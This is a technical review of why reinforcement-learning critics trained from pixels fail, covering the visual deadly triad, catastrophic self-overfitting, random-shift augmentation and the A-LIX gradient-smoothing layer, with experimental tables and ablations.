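| SADA, but altering every image in the actor's update | 410 | 581 | 496 |
| SADA, but altering every image in the critic's update | 358 | 312 | 335 |
| SADA, but altering no images in the critic's update | 655 | 432 | 543 |

Altering every image in the critic's update lowered scores the most, which is consistent with Hansen and colleagues' concern about noisy targets. The scores reflect both how well the agent learned and how well it handled unfamiliar images, so they do not measure instability directly.

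In 2026, agents can learn most of the suite's tasks, including humanoid walking, from images alone. Researchers are still redesigning the encoder and its connection to the critic head.

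## 2022: the case for a visual deadly triad

Random shifts allowed agents to learn from pixels with only the TD loss, and the researchers who introduced them thought that they taught the encoder to ignore small movements of the image. Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, doubted this. In the DeepMind Control Suite the camera keeps a fixed position relative to the body, so an agent gains little from learning to handle shifted views. SAC-AE and other agents had also learned some of the tasks without shifts. Cetin and colleagues argued that shifts prevent a failure at the start of training, when the critic's targets consist mostly of its own random guesses. They attributed this failure to three conditions, which they named the visual deadly triad.

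### When augmentation matters

To find out when shifts help, Cetin and colleagues trained DrQ-v2 on Cheetah Run, where a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run as fast as it can. For some agents, they switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps. Over five runs, these agents did slightly better than agents that kept the shifts. Agents trained without shifts from the start made no consistent progress.

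Switching the shifts off after 200,000 steps also did little harm. The agents almost matched DrQ-v2 but no longer beat it. Switching the shifts off after 500,000 steps on Quadruped Walk, a task with a four-legged body, gave a similar result. Cetin and colleagues suggest that at 200,000 steps the targets still contained enough noise to slow learning a little.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, later tried switching augmentation on or off partway through training on six control tasks. Switching it off after the early stage did no harm, and switching it on late did not help agents that had trained without it recover. Agents therefore seem to need augmentation only early in training, but going without it then does lasting damage.

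These tests do not rule out invariance as the explanation, because an encoder might learn to ignore shifts within 500,000 steps and keep that ability afterwards. Cetin and colleagues addressed this with behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert. They recorded 500,000 steps of an expert policy on Cheetah Run and trained an encoder and policy together to minimise the squared difference between the network's action and the expert's:

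loss = (a − π(o))²

Here o is the stack of images, a is the expert's action and π(o) is the network's action. The method uses no value estimates or bootstrapping, and the researchers did not augment the images. Over five runs, the clones performed as well as the expert. A convolutional encoder can therefore learn to control the cheetah from unaltered images if its targets are correct. Cetin and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks' tendency to learn simple functions first, which they say is enough to prevent overfitting when the learning signal is strong.

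The cloning result may not hold for other tasks or smaller datasets. *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games* (2023) also used behaviour cloning, and augmentation usually raised the training loss but improved play in most cases, so it can help even without TD learning. The cheetah test shows only that an agent given half a million expert steps can do without augmentation on this task.

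### The offline experiment

An agent that learns online changes its policy, its data and its value estimates all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them goes wrong. Cetin and colleagues separated them in an experiment with fixed data:

1. **Exploration.** A random policy collected 15,000 transitions of images, actions and rewards on Cheetah Run. This resembles the data an agent has early in training. The best episode scored 10.8 out of a possible 1,000.
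2. **Policy evaluation.** The encoder and critic trained on these transitions with Sarsa, whose target uses the action that the random policy actually took next. Training continued until the TD loss converged, after 10,000 to 20,000 updates.
3. **Policy improvement.** An actor then trained for 5,000 to 10,000 updates to choose the actions that the converged critic rated most highly.

Within each run, every version of the agent started from the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order. Augmenting the images only during exploration, or only during policy improvement, had no apparent effect on stability or final return. The researchers therefore focused on policy evaluation, where augmentation made a large difference.

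A recent robotics result also suggests augmenting the critic's images rather than the actor's. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on pretrained models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Training stayed stable when only the critic received augmented images, but collapsed when the actor received them. The setting is quite different, since those models start with a working policy.

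The table gives Cetin and colleagues' results. Its third column is the final policy loss with its sign reversed, which for this kind of actor is the critic's average value estimate for the actor's actions.

| Input and method during policy evaluation | Final TD loss | Average estimate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | 0.021 | 0.99 | 86.5 ± 11.3 |
| Unaltered images | 0.0021 | 1.05 | 9.2 ± 12.1 |
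| Low-dimensional state | 0.012 | 1.14 | 79.1 ± 7.7 |
| Unaltered images, frozen random encoder | 0.023 | 0.95 | 43.6 ± 20.2 |
| Unaltered images, frozen pre-trained encoder | 0.012 | 0.99 | 77.6 ± 18.5 |
| Unaltered images, normalised rewards | 18.616 | −3.86 | 38.6 ± 16.5 |
| Unaltered images, 10-step returns | 0.003 | −(−1.24) = 1.24 | 36.5 ± 20.3 |

With shifted images, the agent scored eight times as much as the best episode in its data, but it scored no more than that episode when the images were unaltered. Both cases used the same transitions, so the data contained enough information to learn a much better policy.

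The agent that learned from low-dimensional state had no encoder but used the same critic head and learning rate as the image agents, and it nearly matched the agent trained on shifted images. Freezing an encoder pre-trained on shifted images worked about as well. Even a frozen encoder with random weights led to nearly five times the return of an encoder trained with the TD loss on unaltered images.

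The last two rows show results with the same trainable encoder and unaltered images but a stronger reward signal. Normalising the rewards or using 10-step returns brought the return to about 40% of the level reached with shifts. The loss of 18.616 is not comparable with the others, because normalisation changed the scale of the rewards.

### A low loss on worthless targets

The critic trained on unaltered images had the lowest return and the lowest TD loss, a tenth of the loss with random shifts. The shifts could explain part of that gap, since they keep changing both the estimate and the target. But the critic trained on low-dimensional state saw no shifts either, and its loss was almost six times that of the critic trained on unaltered images.

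In supervised learning, a very low training loss with poor results is a sign of overfitting. Here the critic overfits to targets that it produced itself. The target is r + γQ(s′, a′), and Q starts as a network with random weights. The best episode in the data earned about 0.01 per step. If the untrained network's estimates vary arbitrarily by 0.1 from one state to the next, the differences between targets come mostly from noise. A critic that can distinguish every image reduces its loss fastest by reproducing this noise.

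Bootstrapping also makes the noise persist. If the critic fits one-step targets exactly, each round of fitting replaces an estimate with the reward plus 0.99 times the next state's estimate. The noise shrinks by only 1% per round, so it takes 69 rounds to halve. A lookup table would still reach the right values after a few hundred rounds, but a critic whose encoder has adapted its features to the noise may not, because it has to compute every later estimate from those features.

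Cetin and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how closely the critic's estimates correlated with its own targets and with the actual discounted returns recorded in the data, which the estimates are supposed to predict. With unaltered images, the correlation with the targets was almost perfect throughout training. A well-trained critic should also agree with its targets, but this one agreed before it could have learned anything useful. Its correlation with the actual returns was significantly lower than that of the critic with shifted images.

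The same pattern appeared in agents that learned online, over five runs each on Cheetah Run and Quadruped Walk. With shifts, the value estimates became correlated with their targets only after the agent had learned something useful, whereas without shifts this happened almost immediately.

Cetin and colleagues also split the offline transitions into those with a reward and those without. On a transition without a reward, the target is only the next state's estimate, which is initially random. The critic trained on unaltered images started with much higher TD errors on these transitions than the one trained with shifts. They took this as confirmation that the first critic concentrated on the uninformative part of the loss. The evidence is indirect, but large squared errors produce large gradients, so these transitions would have strongly influenced the early updates.

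They named the outcome catastrophic self-overfitting. The critic fits its own noisy early predictions instead of the rewards, and converges to wrong values that vary sharply from state to state. These values also give the actor little to learn from, because they depend only weakly on the action. The researchers varied the action around each of 128 sampled state–action pairs and measured how much the estimate changed. The average variance was 0.0044 with unaltered images and 0.0129 with shifted ones.

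*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of a low loss with inaccurate values. Suppose a dataset contains only one transition, from state 0 to state 1, and every reward is zero. A critic that assigns C to state 0 and C/γ to state 1 has zero TD error for any C, although both values should be zero.

They also trained value functions on a million on-policy transitions from standard benchmark tasks. Baird's residual method reached the lowest Bellman error, followed by a method that fits targets from a periodically updated copy of the value function, and then by regression on actual returns. Ranking the methods by the accuracy of their values gave a different order. A critic can therefore have a low loss and poor values even without an image encoder or off-policy data, though the cause may not be the same.

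### Why TD learning might favour noise early on

Two other studies suggest that TD learning itself pushes networks in this direction. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed which parts of a value function TD learning corrects first. They considered a lookup table, a fixed policy and very small steps, and split the value function into components that change by different amounts from one state to the next. The error in each component shrinks in proportion to:

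exp(−t(1 − γλ))

Here t is training time and λ measures smoothness. A component with the same value in every state has λ = 1, and one that flips sign at every step has λ = −1. With γ = 0.99, TD learning corrects the constant component at a rate of 0.01 and the alternating one at a rate of 1.99, which is 199 times faster. Regression on actual returns corrects both at the same rate.

For a lookup table this is harmless, and it removes jagged noise quickly. A neural network has to learn to treat neighbouring states differently to fit the jagged parts, and Lyle and colleagues argue that it then generalises poorly. They found that networks trained with TD methods on tasks with frequent rewards generalised less between states than untrained networks did. They also trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function. These networks gave poor estimates for states between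 the training states, which supports the idea that fitting noise early does lasting damage.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, had reported a related effect on three Atari games. They updated a network on one state and measured how much the loss changed for nearby states in the same episode. When the network learned from accurate, fixed targets, the update also reduced the loss on those states. With bootstrapped targets, this benefit was less than a tenth as large, even when the agent learned only from an expert's recorded games. On Ms. Pac-Man, longer returns made the gradients of neighbouring states more similar.

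Their explanation involves the signs of the TD errors. Suppose all rewards are zero, γ is 1 and the estimates for six consecutive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Every TD error is +1, so an update that raises one estimate and its neighbours moves them all towards their targets. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1, and the same update moves half the estimates the wrong way. The network can reduce this conflict by treating each state separately, which is close to memorising.

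Lyle and colleagues found the problem on tasks with frequent rewards, whereas Cetin and colleagues emphasise tasks with sparse rewards. TD learning may therefore weaken generalisation in more settings than the visual triad implies, and small rewards may make the effect worse.

### The three conditions

Cetin and colleagues concluded that the instability depends on three conditions:

1. **Only the TD loss trains the critic and encoder.** The network has no second task, such as reconstructing the image, from which to learn useful features.
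2. **The encoder is convolutional, expressive and unregularised.** The TD loss trains it end to end, and nothing discourages it from responding to fine detail in the images.
3. **Rewards are small and sparse at first.** The targets therefore contain little besides the critic's own estimates.

In their conference slides, Cetin and colleagues attribute the instability to the "joint presence" of the three conditions. The offline experiment supports the second condition most directly, since freezing or removing the encoder helped considerably. It also supports the third, since both changes to the rewards helped.

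The experiment does not test the first condition in the same way, because none of its versions adds another loss. Support for this condition comes from behaviour cloning, which replaces the TD loss, and from earlier agents. CURL, which adds a contrastive loss, averaged 499 on a sparse-reward version of the cartpole task, compared with 316 for DrQ. Cetin and colleagues count this as further evidence, but the standard deviations were 349 and 389, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

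They also listed which design choices in popular agents might counteract each condition. These agents include DER, a version of DQN tuned to learn from little data, and SPR, which adds the task of predicting its own future features.

| Agent | Additional loss | Restriction on the encoder | Stronger reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-AE | Reconstruction | None | None |
| CURL | Contrastive | Shifts | 20-step returns on Atari |
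| RAD and DrQ | None | Shifts, brightness changes | 10-step returns on Atari (DrQ) |
| DrQ-v2 | None | Shifts | 3-step returns |
| DER | None | Filters that do not overlap | 20-step returns |
| SPR | Prediction of future features | Shifts, brightness changes | 10-step returns |

According to Cetin and colleagues, most of these agents counteract at least two conditions. On the control tasks, SAC-AE, RAD and DrQ counteract only one, so counteracting one can be enough. The pattern fits the theory, but researchers added many of these features for other reasons, such as spreading reward information faster.

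Longer returns also have drawbacks. In online tests on Cheetah Run without augmentation, 10-step returns prevented the runs in which an agent never learned. With augmentation, however, they slowed learning and lowered the final score, and 20-step returns significantly reduced scores on the control tasks. Cetin and colleagues attribute the harm to uncorrected bias from older policies' actions. Using longer returns to counter small rewards therefore makes the targets more off-policy.

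### Two triads, two failures

The name invites readers to treat the visual triad as a special case of the deadly triad, but the lists and the failures are different:

| | Deadly triad | Visual deadly triad |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Function approximation, bootstrapping, off-policy learning | TD loss alone, unregularised convolutional encoder, small and sparse early rewards |
| Value estimates | Can grow without bound | Stay in a plausible range but say little about the rewards |
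| TD loss | Grows with the estimates | Falls quickly to a very low level |
| Effect of larger rewards | None on stability in the linear case | Improve learning |
| Evidence | Proofs and exact counterexamples, later Atari experiments | Experiments, mainly on one task |

The two triads overlap, because the TD loss uses bootstrapping and a convolutional encoder is a function approximator. The clearest difference is the rewards, which have no effect on stability in the linear analysis of the 1990s. In the visual triad, their size matters because small rewards are hard to distinguish from the noise in a randomly initialised network.

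The threshold of 100 that van Hasselt and colleagues used to detect soft divergence would probably miss self-overfitting. The failed critic's average estimate in the offline experiment was 1.05, slightly below the 1.14 of the successful critic that learned from low-dimensional state. Neither this average nor the loss would have revealed the problem.

The two triads also differ in the effect of removing one ingredient. The visual triad has no counterpart to the theorems that cover the deadly triad with linear function approximation. In the offline experiment, strengthening the rewards recovered less than half of the return, so the other two conditions still caused considerable harm.

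### How much off-policy learning matters

Off-policy learning is essential to the deadly triad but is not one of Cetin and colleagues' three conditions. Their offline experiment suggests that self-overfitting can occur without it. They used Sarsa to evaluate a random policy on the states it had visited and the next actions it had taken, so the agent corrected each estimate about as often as it used that estimate as a target. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, accidental changes to the values are not a concern under that condition, but the critic trained on unaltered images still failed.

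Cetin and colleagues note that their procedure resembles the method in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021). That method estimates the values of the policy that collected the data, then improves the policy once, which avoids off-policy evaluation. On much of D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets, it beat earlier methods that alternate between evaluation and improvement. The performance of the alternating methods often improved at first and then collapsed, because each round of improvement exploited errors in the value estimates and bootstrapping spread those errors.

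Removing off-policy evaluation did not always improve learning. On HalfCheetah, whose body is similar to the one in Cheetah Run, the alternating version scored 16.3 with data from a random policy, while the one-step version scored 6.9. A random policy tries many actions, so its data gives the critic more evidence about other policies. This comparison used low-dimensional state, so it did not test the effect of encoders.

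Off-policy learning can still contribute to the failure in the full agent in at least two ways, one of which is the choice of actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the general problem that a learned policy may choose actions that are rare in the data, so the critic has to extrapolate, and bootstrapping can then spread the errors. The actor could also choose such actions in the offline experiment, but its choices enter the critic's targets only in online training.

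The other is data reuse. With DrQ-v2's usual batches of 256, the offline critic saw each of its 15,000 transitions about 170 to 340 times, whereas the original DQN used each transition about eight times. Repeating the same few images so often makes it easier for the encoder to memorise them. An on-policy agent has less chance to overfit this way, but Cetin and colleagues did not compare their agents with one, so the size of this effect is unknown.

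Their results therefore support a narrower claim than the title might suggest. In the offline experiment, the critic failed because it bootstrapped with a trainable encoder on limited data. This failure did not require the policy that collected the data to differ from the policy being evaluated.

### Limits of the evidence

The full offline comparison used one task, Cheetah Run, and one kind of data, collected by a random policy. A random policy earns small rewards on this task, and even the best return in the comparison, 86.5 out of 1,000, corresponds to a very early stage of learning. The results of the switch-off test and the correlation with targets held on a second task, but Cetin and colleagues did not report the full set of frozen-encoder and reward-change experiments there. The intermediate returns of 43.6, 38.6 and 36.5 had spreads of 16 to 20 between runs, so their order means little.

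Each remedy changed more than one thing:

- **Low-dimensional state** removed the encoder, but it also replaced tens of thousands of pixel values with a short list that already contains the relevant quantities.
- **The frozen pre-trained encoder** prevented overfitting in the encoder, but its features came from an agent that had already learned successfully with shifts.
- **The frozen random encoder** also kept the features fixed, so the critic head had a more stable input to learn from.
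- **10-step returns** put more rewards into each target, but they also reduced the weight on the bootstrapped estimate and carried reward information back faster.
- **Normalised rewards** changed the scale of the values and therefore the size of the errors relative to the network's initial noise.

The experiment compared trained convolutional encoders with frozen ones and with no encoder, but not with another trainable network that reads images, so it also does not show that the encoder has to be convolutional. The case for convolution rests on Cetin and colleagues' measurements of uneven gradients inside the encoder. Some later work supports the idea that more expressive encoders are more vulnerable. In *Stabilizing Visual Reinforcement Learning via Asymmetric Interactive Cooperation*, Zhai (2023) found that the larger ResNet-18 encoder did no better than a four-layer one on a simulated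 driving task, and attributed this to "oscillating self-overfitting".

Overfitting to TD targets can also occur without image inputs, although Cetin and colleagues found their form of it only with trainable convolutional encoders. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared several explanations for poor data efficiency in control from low-dimensional state. They identified high TD error on held-out transitions as the main cause.

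Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found a related problem in critics that learn from low-dimensional state. For small networks, larger batches lowered the TD error on training data but raised it on held-out data. They then trained a second, passive critic to fit the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was small, the passive critic had a higher held-out error regardless of its own size. Larger main critics produced better targets and tolerated larger batches. Poor targets are therefore harmful even without an encoder. Extra capacity helped here, however, whereas Cetin and colleagues blame the encoder's capacity.

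The most direct challenge to the encoder's role comes from Ma and colleagues, who gave DrQ-v2 an image encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and froze it throughout training. Augmentation still improved learning by a wide margin, although the TD loss could no longer change the encoder. Cetin and colleagues' frozen pre-trained encoder did well without augmentation, but it had learned from the same task, and its critic trained on a small fixed dataset instead of a changing one. Ma and colleagues concluded that the main problem lies in the critic head, which loses its ability to learn from new data.

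## 2022: how the encoder goes wrong, and the A-LIX remedy

Cetin and colleagues trace catastrophic self-overfitting to the gradients that flow from the critic head back into the encoder. Without random shifts, these gradients differ sharply between neighbouring positions in the encoder's output, and training on them makes the features vary just as sharply. The critic can then distinguish almost identical images and fit a different noisy target to each. Their A-LIX layer smooths the gradients without altering the images. It outscored DrQ-v2, but their ablations and work by other groups suggest that random shifts do more than smooth the encoder's gradients.

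### Jagged gradients and jagged features

DrQ-v2's encoder outputs 32 feature maps, each a grid of 35 by 35 numbers. Each number summarises a patch of the image 15 pixels wide, and neighbouring patches are offset by only 2 pixels. Because the patches overlap so much, neighbouring numbers would normally be similar.

In the offline experiment, the encoder trained with shifts produced feature maps that varied smoothly across the image, while the maps of the encoder trained on unaltered images broke up into fine, disconnected patterns. Cetin and colleagues also measured how strongly the features react to tiny changes in the pixels, using the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel. Over 128 stacks of images and four runs, the encoder trained without shifts was on average 2.85 times more sensitive. Their printed formula sums the squared derivatives without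 taking a square root, so if they applied it literally, a typical derivative was only about 1.7 times larger.

The gradients had the same texture as the features. The gradient at one position of a feature map measures how the TD loss would change if the value there rose slightly. In DrQ-v2, a fully connected layer takes the feature maps as input and has a separate weight for every position, so nothing in its design makes neighbouring gradients similar.

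A convolutional filter has the same weights at every position, so its update adds up the contributions of all of them. Take one row of a feature map, where position i applies the filter to patch xᵢ and receives gradient gᵢ. For a single layer, the gradient for the filter's weights is:

g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + g₃x₃ + g₄x₄ + …

If the gradients alternate between +1 and −1, the sum becomes (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₄) + …, which contains only the differences between neighbouring patches. Whatever the patches have in common cancels out, so the update trains the filter on fine detail. Many such updates would produce the jagged features that Cetin and colleagues observed.

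They give two more reasons to think the encoder is at fault. After 5,000 steps of offline training without shifts, the TD loss had extreme peaks when they varied the encoder's weights, but was much smoother when they varied the critic head's weights. They also added a faint checkerboard pattern to the final feature maps of trained agents. This raised the loss far more in the agent trained without shifts than in the one trained with them, so the former's critic head had learned to depend on fine patterns in the features.

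But features and gradients influence each other, so it is hard to tell from these measurements which became jagged first. Cetin and colleagues argue that the gradients did, and the best evidence for this is the effect of smoothing them.

### The normalised discontinuity score

To track the problem during training, Cetin and colleagues defined the normalised discontinuity (ND) score. For each position (i, j) in feature map c, they take the rate of change of z in a random direction v across the map, square it, and average over directions:

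D(z) = average over v of (∂z/∂v)²

They then divide by the squared value at that position and average over all positions and maps:

ND(z) = average over c, i, j of D(z) / z²

In one dimension, the difference between neighbouring gradients can approximate the rate of change. A row that alternates between +1 and −1 then scores 2²/1² = 4, and a constant row scores 0. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 changes neither score, so the measure depends on the pattern of the gradients and not on their overall scale.

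On Cheetah Run, the gradients reaching the encoder's output had much lower ND scores with random shifts than without them, both offline and online. Lower scores also went along with better performance, but this is only a correlation on one task. If the jagged pattern in the gradients changed at random from batch to batch, the updates would mostly cancel over time. To check this, Cetin and colleagues kept a moving average of the gradient at each position and computed the ND score of the average. It was almost the same as the score of a single batch's gradient, so each position kept receiving similar jagged gradients throughout training.

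### Why random shifts would smooth the gradients

Random shifts alter the images and affect the gradients only indirectly. Their smoothing effect comes from how a filter's update combines patches and gradients.

When a shift moves the image, position i applies the filter to a nearby patch instead of xᵢ. The images in a batch receive different shifts, so the gradient at position i multiplies a different nearby patch for each image. If the pattern of gradients stays attached to the positions in the map, as the moving average suggests, the combined update behaves as if each xᵢ were the average of the patches around it. Neighbouring averages are almost equal, so alternating gradients nearly cancel, while a gradient that points the same way across a whole area keeps its full effect.

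This works only if the shifts are large enough for one position to receive its neighbour's patch. In DrQ-v2 the patches are 2 pixels apart and the shifts go up to 4 pixels, so each gradient spreads over up to two positions on either side. The shifts also cut off part of the image's border, but in these tasks the border is nearly always background.

On this account, shifts counteract the second condition of the visual deadly triad, the unregularised encoder, and the agent's ability to ignore image position is a side effect. This also explains why Cetin and colleagues could switch the shifts off after early training. By then the targets contain enough real reward information to produce consistent gradients.

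### Local signal mixing

If smoothing is what matters, a layer inside the encoder can do it without changing the images. Cetin and colleagues call their layer Local Signal Mixing, or LIX. For the number at each position (i, j) in a feature map, LIX draws two random shifts, δx and δy, uniformly between −S and S, where S is the radius. It replaces the number with the map's value at (i + δx, j + δy). That point usually falls between grid positions, so LIX interpolates between the four nearest numbers, giving more weight to closer ones.

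Suppose δx is 0.3 and δy is −0.4. The output at (i, j) is then:

0.42 z(i, j) + 0.28 z(i, j−1) + 0.18 z(i+1, j) + 0.12 z(i+1, j−1)

The encoder's features change little, because neighbouring values are computed from nearly the same patch of the image. In the backward pass, the same weights split the gradient, so 42% of it goes to position (i, j) and the rest to three of its neighbours.

A one-dimensional example with S = 1 shows what this does on average. The shift δ is uniform between −1 and 1, and a position passes a share 1 − |δ| of its gradient to itself and |δ| to the neighbour on the side of the shift. The average of |δ| is ½, so on average a position keeps half of its own gradient and gives a quarter to each neighbour. It also receives a quarter of each neighbour's gradient:

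expected gradient at i = ½gᵢ + ¼gᵢ₋₁ + ¼gᵢ₊₁

The effect depends on how quickly the pattern changes along the row:

| Gradients along the row | Expected gradient where the original was +1 |
|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1, … | ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1, … | ½ + ¼ − ¼ = ½ |
| +1, −1, +1, −1, … | ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0 |

When S = 1, the constant pattern is unchanged, the alternating one disappears, and patterns in between shrink by intermediate amounts. For any S up to 1, a position keeps 1 − S/2 of its gradient on average and gives S/4 to each neighbour. The alternating pattern then shrinks to 1 − S of its original size, so a larger radius smooths more. These are averages over many draws, and a single draw can leave much of the alternating pattern in place.

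Random shifts smooth the gradients only approximately, because padding and strides keep a convolutional encoder from responding identically to a shifted image. LIX smooths each feature map's gradients exactly, within a single image as well as across a batch. It also leaves the pixels alone, so the agent doesn't have to treat a shifted image as equivalent to the original. This is an advantage in tasks where position matters or the image borders contain useful information.

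### Adapting the radius

Smoothing also removes useful detail from the gradients, so the best radius S should fall as the critic's targets improve. Cetin and colleagues' A-LIX extends LIX by adjusting S during training to keep the ND score near a fixed target.

The plain ND score is too erratic for the purpose. It divides by the squared gradient, which is often close to zero. If a gradient is 0.01 and differs from its neighbour by 0.1, the ratio is 100, and a few such positions can dominate the average. A-LIX replaces each ratio with log(1 + ratio), which turns 100 into about 4.6. Calling the resulting score ND*, the agent minimises the following loss with respect to S:

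loss(S) = −S × (ND* − target)

While the score is above the target, raising S lowers the loss, so training increases S and strengthens the smoothing, and S shrinks when the score falls below the target. Soft actor-critic tunes its bonus for random actions in the same way. S starts at 1, and the target is 0.635 on the control tasks and 0.75 on Atari.

On Cheetah Run, where agents learn quickly, S dropped almost immediately. On Quadruped Run it fell much later, once the agent had learned to recover from awkward starting positions. The adjustment uses no information about rewards or scores, so the fall in S supports the claim that the gradients become smoother once the targets become informative.

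### Results on control tasks and Atari

For the DeepMind Control Suite, Cetin and colleagues took DrQ-v2, removed the random shifts, and added an A-LIX layer after each activation in the encoder. They kept DrQ-v2's other settings for each task. The scores below are averages over 10 runs.

| Tasks | Frames | DrQ-v2 | A-LIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 medium | 1.5 million | 548 | 586 |
| 12 medium | 3 million | 671 | 720 |
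| 3 hard (humanoid) | 15 million | 144 | 373 |
| 3 hard (humanoid) | 30 million | 478 | 592 |

A-LIX's largest gain over DrQ-v2 is on the humanoid halfway through training, where it scored more than twice as much. At 3 million frames, each method scored higher on six of the twelve medium tasks. A-LIX's higher average comes from large gains on Cartpole Swingup Sparse, Quadruped Run, Walker Run and Hopper Hop. DrQ-v2's results varied widely between runs on the first three, which fits the idea that random shifts sometimes fail to prevent self-overfitting. The spreads the paper's table gives for A-LIX are almost identical at both checkpoints on every task, which suggests a copying mistake, so they are a poor guide to its consistency. A paired test over all 15 tasks, with five runs each, gave a p-value of about 0.005 in favour of A-LIX.

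A-LIX kept DrQ-v2's 3-step returns on nearly every task, and these help the agent learn from small early rewards. The experiment therefore compares two ways of regularising the encoder, and does not isolate the encoder's effect from the rest of the visual triad.

On Atari 100k, Cetin and colleagues added one A-LIX layer to DER. They also cut its returns from 20 steps to 3 and replaced its encoder, whose large, non-overlapping filters already act as a regulariser, with one like DrQ-v2's. In the scores below, 1 is the human level:

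| | DER | SPR | A-LIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over 26 games | 0.285 | 0.704 | 0.753 |
| Median | 0.161 | 0.415 | 0.411 |
| Games above human level | 2 | 7 | 7 |

A-LIX used no augmentation or additional loss, and it beat SPR on 16 of the 26 games. The mean and median rank the two agents differently because each is sensitive to a few games. A-LIX scored two to three times the human level on Krull, Road Runner and Kangaroo, which raises its mean considerably, while the median depends only on the two games in the middle of the ranking. It seems fair to conclude that A-LIX matched SPR with a simpler agent.

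It is less clear how much of the improvement over DER came from the smoothing, because the A-LIX agent also used a new encoder and shorter returns, and the published ablations do not include a version with those changes and no regularisation.

### What has overtaken A-LIX

Several agents have since done better. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared their agent, DrM, with A-LIX and DrQ-v2 on eight of the suite's hardest tasks, eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and three tasks from Adroit, which simulates a robotic hand. DrM's final scores on the three benchmarks were 65%, 35% and 75% higher than the best baseline's. On the dog tasks, some baseline runs learned and then suddenly collapsed.

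Xu and colleagues blamed the policy network instead. Early in training, agents often barely moved, and at those times many neurons in that network were almost inactive. A-LIX did not reduce the share of inactive neurons, but DrM reduces it by partly resetting the network's weights at intervals. So smoothing the encoder's gradients leaves at least one other cause of failure in place.

DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, also outperformed DrQ-v2. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it averaged 786 over 20 control tasks learned from images after one million steps, compared with 705 for DrQ-v2. The paper's table swaps the mean and median labels. The comparison did not include A-LIX. BBF, a value-based agent from 2023 with a larger, ResNet-style encoder, reached human-level scores on Atari 100k.

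In *V-Simba*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept random shifts and redesigned the network around them. Their agent solved or nearly solved all three sparse-reward Adroit tasks within a million frames. No other agent in the comparison, which included A-LIX, solved the hammer task in that time.

### What the ablations say about the cause

A-LIX combines several changes, and Cetin and colleagues tested variants that contain only some of them. Each comparison used four or five runs on a small number of tasks.

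| Variant | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how strongly the last convolutional layer can react to its input | Better than no regularisation on some tasks, worse than random shifts |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the feature gradients with a fixed-shape kernel, whose width follows the ND score | Better than no regularisation, worse than random shifts |
| Fixed LIX | Mixes features with a constant radius | More stable than random shifts on Quadruped Run |
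| Adaptive shifts | Shifts the images by an amount that follows the ND score | Better final scores than fixed shifts on Quadruped Run |

Spectral normalisation makes the features less sensitive overall but does not make neighbouring features agree. It helps only modestly, which suggests that the 2.85-fold difference in sensitivity is mostly a symptom. Making features consistent between neighbouring positions helps more, and once the encoder is stable, it also becomes less sensitive.

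The Gaussian result is harder to reconcile with the theory. This variant smooths the gradients without changing the features, so it is the most direct test of the claim that jagged gradients cause the failure. Under the theory, it should have done about as well as random shifts, but it did worse than even the basic version with a fixed shift size. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the kernel removed too much of the information in the gradients.

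That may be right, since the kernel may have settled at too large a width. But LIX also acts as a fixed kernel on average, as the ½ and ¼ weights in the one-dimensional example show. If only the average smoothing mattered, a Gaussian of similar width would do nearly as well. Unlike the Gaussian, LIX and random shifts also make the features slightly random. The critic head then never gets exactly the same input twice, which makes noisy targets harder to memorise. On this reading, A-LIX works partly by regularising the critic head as well as the encoder.

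The adaptive radius helped consistently, but less. On Quadruped Run, it raised the final scores of both LIX and random shifts. Both versions of LIX also avoided the failed runs that occurred with shifts. On Cheetah Run, LIX layers improved the final score only slightly. On four Atari games, A-LIX was always among the two best variants, and LIX generally beat random shifts. The exception was Crazy Climber, where Cetin and colleagues suspect that ignoring small shifts is useful in itself. Invariance may therefore explain part of the benefit of random shifts in some games, even if it explains little on the control tasks.

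### Independent tests of the mechanism

Other groups have tested parts of this account, though none of the studies below repeated the ND measurements.

The result that fits the gradient-smoothing theory least well was published before it, in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Its encoders learned from a separate task and then stayed frozen while the agents learned to act. On the DeepMind Control Suite, these agents still did best with random shifts, even though a frozen encoder receives no updates and so cannot benefit from smoother gradients. Ma and colleagues later got the same result with an encoder pre-trained on photographs. In both cases, the shifts must have helped the layers after the encoder.

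The same 2020 paper introduced a forerunner of LIX called subpixel random shift, which interpolates between the four nearest pixels around a random point. Its developers applied it to the encoder's compressed output so they could store that output in the replay buffer instead of the images. A-LIX uses a similar layer to smooth the encoder's gradients, although the earlier layer had already worked in a setting with no such gradients to smooth.

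Zhai examined instability in larger encoders on CARLA, a driving simulator, with a measure of how much an encoder's updates contradict one another over time:

oscillation = (sum of the sizes of the updates) / (size of the sum of the updates)

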